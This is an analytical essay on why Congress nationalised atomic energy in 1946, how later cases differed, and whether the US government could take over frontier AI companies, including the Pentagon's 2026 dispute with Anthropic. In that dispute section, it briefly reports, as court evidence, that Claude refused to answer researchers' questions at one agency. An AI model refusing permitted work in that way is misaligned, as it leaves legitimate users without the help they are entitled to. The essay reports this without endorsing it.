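Americans were also more used to public enterprise than before the 1930s. In 1933 Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Y-12's *USAEC, David Lilienthal and Oak Ridge*, a local history from the Oak Ridge weapons plant, recounts that David Lilienthal was one of the TVA's first three directors, and during the Manhattan Project he managed twelve major construction projects to supply power. Oak Ridge was by far the largest customer. Truman later chose Lilienthal as the first chairman of the AEC.

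The TVA showed members of Congress that a federal board could run a large technical business, and gave the new commission an experienced head. But it had existed for twelve years before Hiroshima, so it doesn't explain why Congress acted when it did. It was also a poor precedent for a government monopoly, since private companies went on selling electricity in most of the country. The Manhattan Project was a closer model. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia, the War Department's lawyers based their proposed organisation on the project's structure.

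The Canadian spy case came too late to explain the ownership clauses, because Truman's letter demanding exclusive federal ownership is dated fifteen days before the news broke. Its effect on how quickly the bill passed is harder to judge. It gave senators another reason to finish the bill, but it also strengthened those who wanted military control or tighter secrecy, and McMahon's committee took another two months to report.

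### Britain and France

Two other governments set up atomic institutions soon after the war without owning anything like Hanford. In France, Charles de Gaulle's provisional government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (Atomic Energy Commission) on 18 October 1945, 73 days after Hiroshima. In Britain, the House of Commons held its main debate on the principle of an atomic energy bill on 8 October 1946, and the bill became law on 6 November, 457 days after Hiroshima.

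The French case is weak evidence about legislatures, because de Gaulle's government acted by ordinance three days before voters elected a new assembly. Britain is more useful, but its cabinet, unlike Truman, could expect to get its bill, because it had a large majority and was already nationalising industries such as coal. British ministers also had a reason to hurry, since the American Act had cut off much of the cooperation they had expected.

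Even so, Britain took only about three months longer than the United States, so inheriting large plants was evidently not necessary for a quick law. The British Parliament gave the minister of supply powers to control atomic production and to compulsorily acquire minerals, materials and plant, but unlike Congress, it did not make the state the owner of all fissionable material from the start. This roughly fits the idea that owning the plants mattered more for a law's reach than for its speed, although one pair of countries can't establish that.

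Like the United States, Britain and France had no established private atomic industry. Comparing the three countries can therefore show the effect of inheriting plants, but not the effect of having no industry to fight. A private industry could have slowed all three governments down.

### Speed and reach

Alarm about the bomb and the decline of the project were probably the main reasons the American law passed so quickly. The alarm brought Congress to the subject within a month, and the decline made delay harmful. Federal ownership added to the pressure from the decline, since the government itself bore the losses from delay. There was also no atomic industry, so Congress avoided a fight that might have lasted longer than the one over the Army. Truman's messages probably saved less time, because Congress abandoned the bill that accompanied the first.

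The law's reach had several causes. Congress could give the commission nearly the whole existing field because the government already owned it. Congress banned private ownership of future material mainly because members thought the material too dangerous, and the ban was easy to impose because nobody was yet selling it. The spy case made the secrecy clauses harsher.

If DuPont had owned Hanford in 1945, Congress would probably still have passed an atomic energy law within a year or two. But that law would most likely have let the company keep its plant under licence and inspection, and given the federal government the power to buy it if necessary. This is a guess, and the later American laws, which Congress wrote when companies did have a stake, are better evidence.

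## What happened when private owners had a stake?

If the 1946 Act passed easily because no established industry stood to lose from it, later laws should have been harder to pass once companies had a stake. The closest comparison is atomic energy in 1954, when electricity companies and manufacturers wanted reactors of their own.

### Why companies wanted reactors

The 1946 Act barred companies from owning reactors, but several learned how to build them. The AEC kept the Army's contractors because it could not practically replace them. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), written by two historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this as the one practical way to give private industry some access to the technology. In 1947 the AEC also let an advisory group led by the president of Detroit Edison, an electricity company, look through its secret work for commercial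 possibilities.

In the summer of 1950 Charles Thomas of the Monsanto chemical company offered to design, build and run reactors at the company's expense. The reactors would make both electricity and plutonium. Their electricity would at first cost more than electricity from coal, so Monsanto would make up the difference by selling the plutonium to the AEC, which needed it for weapons. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical made a similar offer that autumn. In January 1951 the AEC began giving security clearances to company engineers, who could then study its reactor data and report on whether a commercial plant was feasible. More companies joined in 1952, and in the spring of 1953 executives, engineers and academics founded a trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum.

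These studies also helped the companies politically. Herbert Marks, a former general counsel of the AEC, observed that the companies had learned enough from them to speak with confidence about what the law should say (Marks, in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development*). Publicly owned electricity systems took no part in the studies until late 1953.

So by then the companies had knowledge and plans, but no reactors that a law could take from them. They also wanted federal money. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a month of hearings from June 1953, with more than fifty witnesses from 46 companies, agencies and other organisations, and most of them said that nuclear power would need government help. Officials thought the country would eventually need nuclear power, though probably not for at least a generation. Their more urgent concern was that the Soviet Union would win prestige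 by producing useful nuclear power first. In February 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress to end the monopoly.

### What the 1954 Act opened

Congress began the new law by declaring atomic energy "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". Private companies, public agencies and cooperatives could now own and operate reactors and use nuclear fuel with a licence from the AEC. They could also get access to more technical information and patent more of their inventions.

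Companies did not get everything they wanted. The AEC argued that government ownership of the fuel inside privately owned reactors would be impractical, and industry generally agreed. Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox, warned that it would put investors off. The Joint Committee insisted on federal ownership anyway, because it thought Congress would never let companies own enough material to make weapons. The AEC kept title to fissionable material until Congress changed the law in 1964, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Act.

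Congress later gave up its monopoly on reactors but kept its monopoly on fissionable material, which suggests that danger was the main reason it banned private ownership of the material in 1946. If it had banned ownership only because nobody wanted to own any, it should have lifted that ban first when companies asked.

### Who would sell the electricity?

The worst quarrel was between private utilities and supporters of public power, who both wanted reactors. In the mid-1950s private utilities had about 65 per cent of the country's electricity capacity. Public systems and cooperatives had nearly 20 per cent, up from 4 or 5 per cent in 1932, and factories, mines and railways generated the rest for themselves. The public systems had grown largely because the federal government built dams and gave them priority in buying the cheap power. Their supporters wanted the same policy for reactors,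 since taxpayers had paid for the technology. They said a law opening the field to private companies was premature and would "give away" public property.

Marks recalls that people made such arguments in 1946 too, but that they "had no practical significance" because competitive atomic power was many years off. Congress could therefore leave the question alone. By 1954 a market was close enough to fight over, though no commercial reactor was running. This is good evidence for the claim about private stakes, because much the same argument caused far more trouble once money depended on the answer.

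A plan for a coal-fired power station made the dispute over the bill worse. The administration planned to have the AEC buy electricity from a group of private utilities, which would build the station on the Mississippi. This purchase, known as the Dixon-Yates contract, would offset power that the AEC would otherwise have bought from the TVA. Democrats in Congress suspected the administration of using the AEC to undermine the TVA, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986). Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico proposed an amendment limiting the AEC to contracts for power delivered directly to its own sites, but the Senate rejected it on 21 July by 55 votes to 36 (Voteview, *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 189*). Opponents of the bill also mounted a filibuster that Holl, Anders and Buck call one of the longest in the Senate's history.

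The Senate voted to let federal agencies build commercial nuclear power stations, but the conference committee removed the provision. The final Act barred the AEC from building plants solely to sell power. In return, public systems and cooperatives got preference when the AEC granted commercial licences or sold electricity from its own reactors. Marks doubted that the preference for licences would matter much. Preference can decide who gets to build a dam because a river has only a few good sites. But a reactor can go almost anywhere with enough customers, so the AEC could license both a public plant and a private one if there was enough fuel.

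### Patents again

In 1946 manufacturers and patent lawyers attacked compulsory licensing as a threat to private property. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman and a former investment banker, argued for it in 1954 on behalf of a Republican president who wanted to encourage private enterprise. A few companies had learned the technology as AEC contractors, and Strauss feared they would use their patents to keep everyone else out. He wanted a transition period in which they would have to license inventions developed under government contracts.

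Congress settled on five years of compulsory licensing. Mazuzan and Walker write that the rule survived a sustained argument in the conference committee. Private companies could now gain from the rule as well as lose by it, because a manufacturer that had never worked for the AEC had good reason to want access to a contractor's patents. Companies in the new industry therefore had conflicting interests.

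### Was the 1954 Act harder to pass?

The bill's formal passage was much quicker than that of the 1946 Act, but far more members voted against it.

| Measure | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| From introduction of the successful bill to signature | 224 days | 61 days |
| From the executive's first full draft to signature | About 12 months | About 15 months |
| House vote on passage | 265–79 (23 per cent against) | 231–154 (40 per cent against) |
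| Senate vote on passage | Voice vote | 57–28 (33 per cent against) |
| First conference report | Both chambers accepted it in a day | The Senate rejected it |

The 61 days understate how long the 1954 Act took. Sterling Cole, the New York Republican who chaired the Joint Committee, introduced the final bill on 30 June 1954, but he had introduced an earlier version in April, and the AEC's staff had prepared a draft in May 1953. Cole disliked the two bills that came out of that draft because they gave the president too much unrestricted authority, so he and his colleagues wrote their own. The committee spent about five weeks reviewing it line by line, then held hearings from 3 May to 18 June. The 1946 Act also had a long history before its introduction, and the two laws took roughly the same time when measured from the executive's first full draft.

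Congress also had advantages in 1954 that it had lacked in 1946. It had a permanent committee, drawn from both chambers, with eight years' experience of the subject, and it did not have to settle who would control the bomb. These advantages probably offset some of the delay caused by the fight over public power.

The record therefore supports the prediction that private stakes would make atomic laws more contentious, but not that they would make them slower to pass. Most of the opposition, though, came from people defending a public enterprise rather than from companies defending their property. The companies wanted the bill to pass because it opened a business that the law had closed to them. A law that restricted their business might have fared quite differently.

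### The limit on liability

Congress said little in 1954 about what would happen if a reactor failed. The committee reports claimed it was now "evident" that wider participation need not endanger the public, and left the safety standards to the AEC. The companies were less confident about risking their own money. In its first round of proposals for power reactors, the AEC approved two from private groups. Marks notes that these groups asked for no substantial federal help except with insurance.

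Insurers had no record of reactor accidents on which to base a price. Even by pooling their resources, they would cover only $60 million of damage to the public from any one reactor. In March 1957, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study commissioned by the AEC estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers and utilities told Congress that they could not risk their companies with so little insurance.

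The Price-Anderson Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1957, required the operator of a large reactor to buy the $60 million of private insurance. The government would pay for the next $500 million of damage. Nobody, including the companies that had supplied the parts, was liable for damage beyond $560 million. After the worst accident considered in the Brookhaven study, victims would have received at most 8 cents for each dollar of property damage, unless Congress voted them more.

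DuPont had asked for similar protection at Hanford, but it had given up any profit and the government owned the plant, whereas the utilities would own their reactors and keep the profits. The utilities could get these terms because the government badly wanted private reactors and could not make anyone build them. The government could have built reactors itself, and Marks mentions a bill by Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee for six experimental federal power reactors, but Congress did not enact it. A private industry can therefore influence a law without blocking anything, by declining to invest until the terms improve.

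### The Navy and radio

The Joint Committee's lawyer, George Norris, took the licensing provisions of the 1954 Act almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, under which the federal government licensed radio stations. After the First World War, the Navy had tried to get a government monopoly on radio, which would have been much closer to the 1946 Act. The Navy owned most of the coastal stations at the time.

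Before the war the main commercial operator was the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America, a subsidiary of a British firm. In late 1916 a committee of government departments drafted a bill that would let naval stations carry commercial messages and let the Navy buy coastal stations from owners who wanted to sell. Marconi's general manager, Edward Nally, objected that the company would have to compete with a government that could undercut its prices (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, wanted to go further and recommended that the government buy every commercial station within two years and license no new ones.

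Daniels argued on national security grounds, telling Congress a week before the United States entered the war that private stations were "a serious menace to our neutrality" (Daniels (1917), in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*). The committee was still considering the bill when war came, and on 7 April 1917 the Navy took control of all radio stations. It then cited wartime necessity as a reason to buy the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and Marconi's coastal stations. Howeth writes that Daniels believed in the adage that possession is nine-tenths of the law.

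The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries reopened the question a month after the armistice, and its *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918) covers five days of hearings. George Edmonds, a Pennsylvania congressman, rebuked Daniels for buying the stations after the committee had declined to approve such a purchase. Marconi led the opposition, with help from a national wireless association. On 16 January 1919, 66 days after the armistice, the committee unanimously set the bill aside, and Congress never took it up again.

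Howeth attributes part of this defeat to the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans won both chambers. But the new members did not take their seats until March 1919, and the committee that rejected the bill still had a Democratic chairman, Joshua Alexander, who had introduced the original version. Republican hostility to public ownership therefore does not fully explain the committee's vote.

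The federal government's ownership of existing radio stations was evidently not enough to give it a monopoly, because Marconi could still build new ones once wartime controls ended. Daniels therefore needed a law to keep private companies out, as Truman did in 1945 for atomic plants that nobody had yet built. Only Truman got one. Marconi had been in business before the war and intended to resume, whereas no company had ever sold atomic power. The bomb was also far more frightening than a radio station, and many people outside government already understood and used radio.

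After the defeat, naval officers worked through a private company to end British control, one of their aims. In April 1919 they persuaded General Electric not to sell Marconi its Alexanderson alternator, a machine for very long-distance transmission. Marconi had offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters. General Electric then bought the British shares in American Marconi and used the business to create the Radio Corporation of America, incorporated on 17 October 1919. As Howeth explains, the Radio Corporation's charter barred foreigners from serving as directors and from voting more than 20 per cent of the shares, and the board invited a naval officer to its meetings. The Navy thus got American control without a law or ownership of the company.

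The government returned the remaining private stations on 1 March 1920. Congress had to pass a resolution that June before naval stations could carry commercial messages, and then only where private service was inadequate. It did not pass a general licensing law until February 1927, more than eight years after the armistice.

### The rubber plants

The government owned its synthetic-rubber plants as completely as it owned Hanford, and eventually sold them. Japan cut off most of America's natural rubber in early 1942. The government then spent about $700 million on factories to make a substitute. Tyre, chemical and oil companies ran them under contract and supplied much of the skill, an arrangement similar to the one at Oak Ridge.

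Little about the rubber was secret, though, and a large industry was already using it. Tyre makers could use it as soon as it left the plant, while the government was the only customer for plutonium. After the war the question was when to sell the factories and how to protect smaller manufacturers that depended on them for supplies. In 1948 Congress decided to keep the factories for the time being in case another war cut off natural rubber, and the Korean War then delayed a sale.

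Eisenhower signed the Rubber Producing Facilities Disposal Act on 7 August 1953, nearly eight years after Japan surrendered. Congress created a commission to negotiate the sale of the government's rubber plants and told it to seek a competitive industry in which small firms could get a fair share of the rubber. Under the act, the sales would go through unless either chamber voted to stop them. Most of the plants went to private companies in 1955.

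Federal ownership may have made the delay easier to tolerate. The plants kept producing while Congress argued, whereas the Los Alamos laboratory was losing its scientists in early 1946. The companies that wanted to buy the plants could also earn fees in the meantime.

### Airport screeners

Of these cases, the Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001 is the strongest evidence that a law can pass quickly even when private owners have a stake. Before the attacks of 11 September, American airlines were responsible for screening passengers, and most hired contractors to do it. President George W. Bush signed the law that replaced these contractors with federal employees on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks.

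The Senate passed its bill 100 to 0 on 11 October. Republican leaders in the House preferred to keep private screeners under federal supervision, and on 1 November the House rejected the Senate's version 218 to 214. The two chambers then agreed to put federal screeners in almost every commercial airport within a year. Private contractors would continue at five airports as a trial, and from November 2004 any airport could ask to go back to them.

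The screening companies had a real stake, and the close House vote suggests that keeping them had plenty of support, though much of it probably came from members who disliked enlarging the federal workforce. But the companies were easy to replace. They mainly supplied low-paid workers under contracts that the airlines could end, so the government had no plant like Hanford to buy and little other property to pay for. The airlines were much more powerful, and they were glad to lose a job that cost them money and exposed them to lawsuits. A separate law, enacted eleven days after the attacks, had also offered them up to $5 billion in grants and $10 billion in loan guarantees.

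### What the cases can test

| Case | Who owned or ran it | Trigger | Time to law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The government owned the plants | Hiroshima | 360 days | Government monopoly |
| Atomic energy, 1954 | The government owned the reactors, and companies wanted their own | Progress on reactors and rivalry with the Soviet Union | 61 days from the final bill, or about 15 months from the first draft | Private reactors under licence |
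| Reactor liability, 1957 | Companies were planning private reactors | Insurers would not cover a major accident | Three years from the 1954 Act | A cap on liability and a federal guarantee |
| Radio after 1918 | The Navy owned most coastal stations, many of them formerly private | End of the First World War | No monopoly law, and over eight years to a licensing law | Private stations under licence |
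| Synthetic rubber | The government owned the plants and companies ran them | End of the Second World War | Nearly eight years | Sale to industry |
| Airport screening, 2001 | Private contractors worked for the airlines | The attacks of 11 September | 69 days | Federal screeners |

Radio and rubber show that federal ownership of the plants does not by itself produce a quick law or a lasting monopoly. Airport screening shows that Congress can take over a private activity in weeks. A weaker and safer claim about 1946 is that federal ownership helped because no strong company wanted the field for itself.

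The cases also suggest that whether companies stand to gain or lose matters more than whether they have a stake at all. Companies gained from the laws of 1954 and 1957 and from the sale of the rubber plants. Marconi stood to lose its future business to the Navy, so it organised and won. The screening firms also stood to lose theirs, but they were weak and the airlines didn't defend them.

I would not put much weight on this pattern by itself, since it is easy to find a pattern in six cases after learning how they ended.

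Alarm is another obvious explanation for the speed of each law. Congress took over a field quickly only in 1946 and 2001, both times after a sudden and frightening event. Nothing comparable happened before the decisions on radio, rubber or reactor liability. The cases can't separate the effect of alarm from the effect of weak private opposition, because both were present in 1946 and 2001.

The 1954 Act took either 61 days or 15 months, depending on the starting point. The 1957 Act is hardly an independent case, because it came from the same committee and involved the same industry. These laws are useful for comparison because they differ in who owned what, but they aren't a random sample of American laws, so they can't show how often Congress succeeds or fails in general.

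The most useful comparison would be a case in which a sudden disaster led Congress to restrict a rich, well-organised industry that owned its plants and wanted to keep them. None of these cases fits that description. Marconi came closest to being such an industry, but there had been no disaster, while the airport contractors faced a disaster without having the wealth or the property.

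## Who owns frontier AI, and could the government take it over?

Private companies own nearly everything that goes into a frontier AI model. In 1945 the federal government owned the bomb plants, almost all the plutonium and enriched uranium, and most of the wartime inventions. In AI, data centres are the nearest equivalent to the plants, and advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to the plutonium and uranium. Trained models, training methods and skilled staff are the nearest equivalent to the wartime inventions and know-how.

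| Property in 1945 | AI counterpart | Who has it now | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors and separation plants | Data centres | Cloud companies and some AI developers | Many also serve customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Mostly the companies that own the data centres | Factories abroad make most of them, and they have many other uses |
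| Patents and secret methods | Model weights and training methods | AI developers | Weights are easy to copy, and rivals have their own |
| Contractors' engineers | Research staff | AI developers employ them | This match is close, since both groups could resign |

### Data centres

A developer trains a model by running many thousands of chips together for weeks or months, then needs more chips to serve customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buys much of this capacity from other companies. When it went public in November 2026, it disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). About $70 billion of that was due within twelve months.

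The Manhattan Project had cost $2 billion by August 1945, or roughly $37 billion at today's prices. One AI company has promised to spend more than twenty times as much, though over a longer period and partly to serve ordinary customers.

The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Amazon and Google among Anthropic's partners in these commitments. At Hanford, the government owned the plant and DuPont ran it. Anthropic owns its models, but other companies own much of the infrastructure that runs them. A government that took over Anthropic would get many supply contracts but relatively few buildings. If it took over Amazon's data centres instead, it would also have to supply computing to shops, banks and hospitals.

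The same companies own large parts of one another. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google around 13 per cent. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders together hold about 10 per cent. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic raised $26 billion privately from investors including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. By contrast, DuPont's financial interest in Hanford was a fee of one dollar. A law that cut Anthropic's value would cost several of the world's largest companies money, along with anyone whose savings include its shares.

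### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the chips that developers use for training. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The wartime atomic project also depended on foreign supply, since most of its uranium came from the Belgian Congo. But the difficult step in 1945 was turning ore into bomb material, which happened in federal plants in Tennessee and Washington State. The difficult step in making chips happens mostly in Taiwan, where Congress can't take ownership of the factories.

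The government also had little competition for uranium during the war, whereas every large technology company now wants advanced chips. These chips are useful for drug research, weather forecasting and video as well as frontier AI. Congress hardly affected anyone's existing business when it claimed all fissionable material in 1946, but claiming all advanced chips would affect much of the economy.

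In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 9.9 per cent in the American chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Intel was in trouble at the time and had fallen behind TSMC, so the stake gives the government very little control over the chips that frontier developers use.

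### Models, methods and people

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The government can keep a piece of plutonium from everyone else by locking it up. Weights can be copied, so if the government took a company's weights, it would also have to find and delete every other copy to be the only holder.

Even then, its rivals would have their own models. Google, OpenAI and xAI each trained theirs separately, as did Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate comes from general benchmarks, so the lag could be longer for particular dangerous skills, and it may have changed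 since.

The lag between closed models and downloadable ones limits what a takeover could achieve. If the government seized every closed American model tomorrow and the lag were three months, then within a few months anyone could download a model about as capable as those seized, unless the government also stopped the releases. It has no power to stop them in China. By comparison, the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb.

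Developers keep their training methods secret, which makes the methods harder to copy than weights and makes them a different kind of property, trade secrets. When California required developers to publish information about their training data, xAI claimed that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation, as Lawfare recounts. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law's general disclosure requirements threatened any trade secret. xAI has appealed. The court did not have to decide what would happen if a law demanded the secrets themselves, as a federal takeover would.

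Much of a frontier lab's know-how is in the heads of its staff, as it was at Hanford. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, assumes that a determined government can rewrite any law in its way, asks what would happen afterwards, and describes labs as much more temperamental than steel foundries. That comparison seems right. Groves could threaten to exclude Szilard from the only reactor project in the country, but an AI researcher who dislikes a federal owner can join another company or move abroad. California, where most of the leading labs are, does not enforce noncompete agreements.

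### Powers short of ownership

The government can influence the companies without owning them. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. These export controls slow foreign rivals, but they don't restrict how American companies train or use models at home.

The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's laboratories, has some of the world's fastest scientific supercomputers, including machines at Oak Ridge and Livermore. These are the closest thing to a federal plant for AI. They are much smaller than the largest private clusters, and scientists already use them for other work, including maintaining nuclear weapons. The department can test models on them and train small ones, but it would need many more chips to compete at the frontier.

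The strongest power on paper is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government can put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions that the president considers necessary. The government routinely prioritises its own orders, but it has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far courts would let that power go. The Act also lets the government collect information, which President Joe Biden used to make AI companies report on their training.

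These powers let the government demand a product or service, but they don't transfer a company's property outright. The more the government demands, the harder the order is to defend legally. An order for faster access to an existing model would be easy to defend. An order to supply it without the company's usual restrictions is a less clear case. The government could argue that the model is the same and only the terms of sale have changed, while the company could answer that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government. An order to retrain the model without its safety restrictions would look much more like a demand for a new product. It might also compel the company to express values it rejects, which raises a free speech question.

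Procurement is simpler. The government can refuse to buy from companies that don't accept its terms. This works best when a supplier has no other customers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried several of these powers on Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by that Friday.

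Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes that let officials exclude a supplier whose products might compromise government systems. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile. If Anthropic's technology was a danger to the military, it was odd to claim that national defence required the government to have it.

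The company challenged both decisions and the courts split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the first statute did not apply, because it covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system and Anthropic was not an adversary. She also found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly, and Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, quotes her calling the decision "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that under her ruling the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

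A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second statute. That law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, so the government did not have to prove hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

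The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Buying a working copy of a model therefore does not give the Pentagon the kind of control the Army had over its plutonium, because what the model does could still depend on the company's choices.

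Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the decision stands, officials will be able to use a law written to deal with hostile suppliers against an American company whose terms they dislike, a change that The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also notes.

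The dispute tested federal power, with mixed results. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems, which hurt Anthropic and the contractors that relied on Claude. But it did not get Claude without the restrictions, as it had asked. The exclusion also did no visible damage to Anthropic's wider business. The company's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, and no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

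Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, unlike the companies that accepted the government's patent terms during the war. But Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act remains untested, and a company with weaker sales might have given in before any court heard the case. Rozenshtein noted that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Proposals for public ownership

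People have proposed several larger federal roles, and some that invoke the Manhattan Project would not involve federal ownership at all.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating for supplies. The proposal called for the Manhattan Project's urgency and budget, but not for government ownership of the resulting models.

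Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar prediction in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to become closely involved by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with the leading labs and cloud companies. He compared its likely relationship with them to the Pentagon's with a defence manufacturer such as Lockheed Martin. The companies would formally volunteer, and the most sensitive research would move to secure sites. In such a venture, private shareholders could keep their property while the state directed the work.

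Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further on 18 June 2026, when he introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a public fund worth about $7 trillion at the valuations of the time. Paying out 5 per cent a year would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A commission would vote the shares and could block company decisions.

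The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to the bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. This extends well beyond the labs to companies such as Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. Amazon or Microsoft would have to split data centres that serve both AI and other customers, which seems unrealistic in that time.

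OpenAI's version is much smaller. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the public 5 per cent of their equity. A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no talks about such a plan. President Donald Trump later told TIME that he "might" take stakes in both companies, although he firmly rejected nationalising them, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports. A 5 per cent stake would give the public some of the profits and give the companies a shareholder with an interest in their success, but it would not let the government decide how they train or release models.

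Others want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, argues that if the people building AI think it could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, a public authority should own it, as governments own those weapons. He suggests that Anthropic's owners sell the company to the European Union instead of listing it on the stock market. He concedes that a bomb requires rare material and a visible industry, while the barriers to advanced AI are falling month by month.

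The politics have moved faster than the legal plans. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune was sceptical of smaller stakes, arguing that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout. That criticism is now less convincing for Anthropic, which lost $567 million from operations in the third quarter on revenue of about $17 billion. Still, Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect the company to generate cash over a full year until 2030.

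### What would a takeover cost?

Under the Fifth Amendment, courts normally set just compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a publicly traded company, the share price is the obvious starting point.

Anthropic closed its first day of trading on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI was not listed but was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The table uses these two figures, and the last row uses Sanders's estimate.

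| Purchase | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI | $160 billion |
| Half of both | $1.6 trillion |
| All of both | $3.15 trillion |
| Half of every company covered by Sanders's bill | $7 trillion |

Buying both companies would cost nearly 1,600 times what the Manhattan Project had cost by August 1945, or about 85 times after adjusting for inflation. As a share of the economy, which is the most useful comparison, the bomb project cost about 0.9 per cent of one year's American output, while the two companies would cost about 10 per cent. That is close to half of what the federal government spends in a year.

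Even that would not buy every frontier AI developer. Google's AI lab is part of Alphabet, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which was worth about $1.95 trillion in November. Most of SpaceX's assets are rockets and satellites, so the government could try to take only the AI business, but a court would then have to value a business that has no share price of its own.

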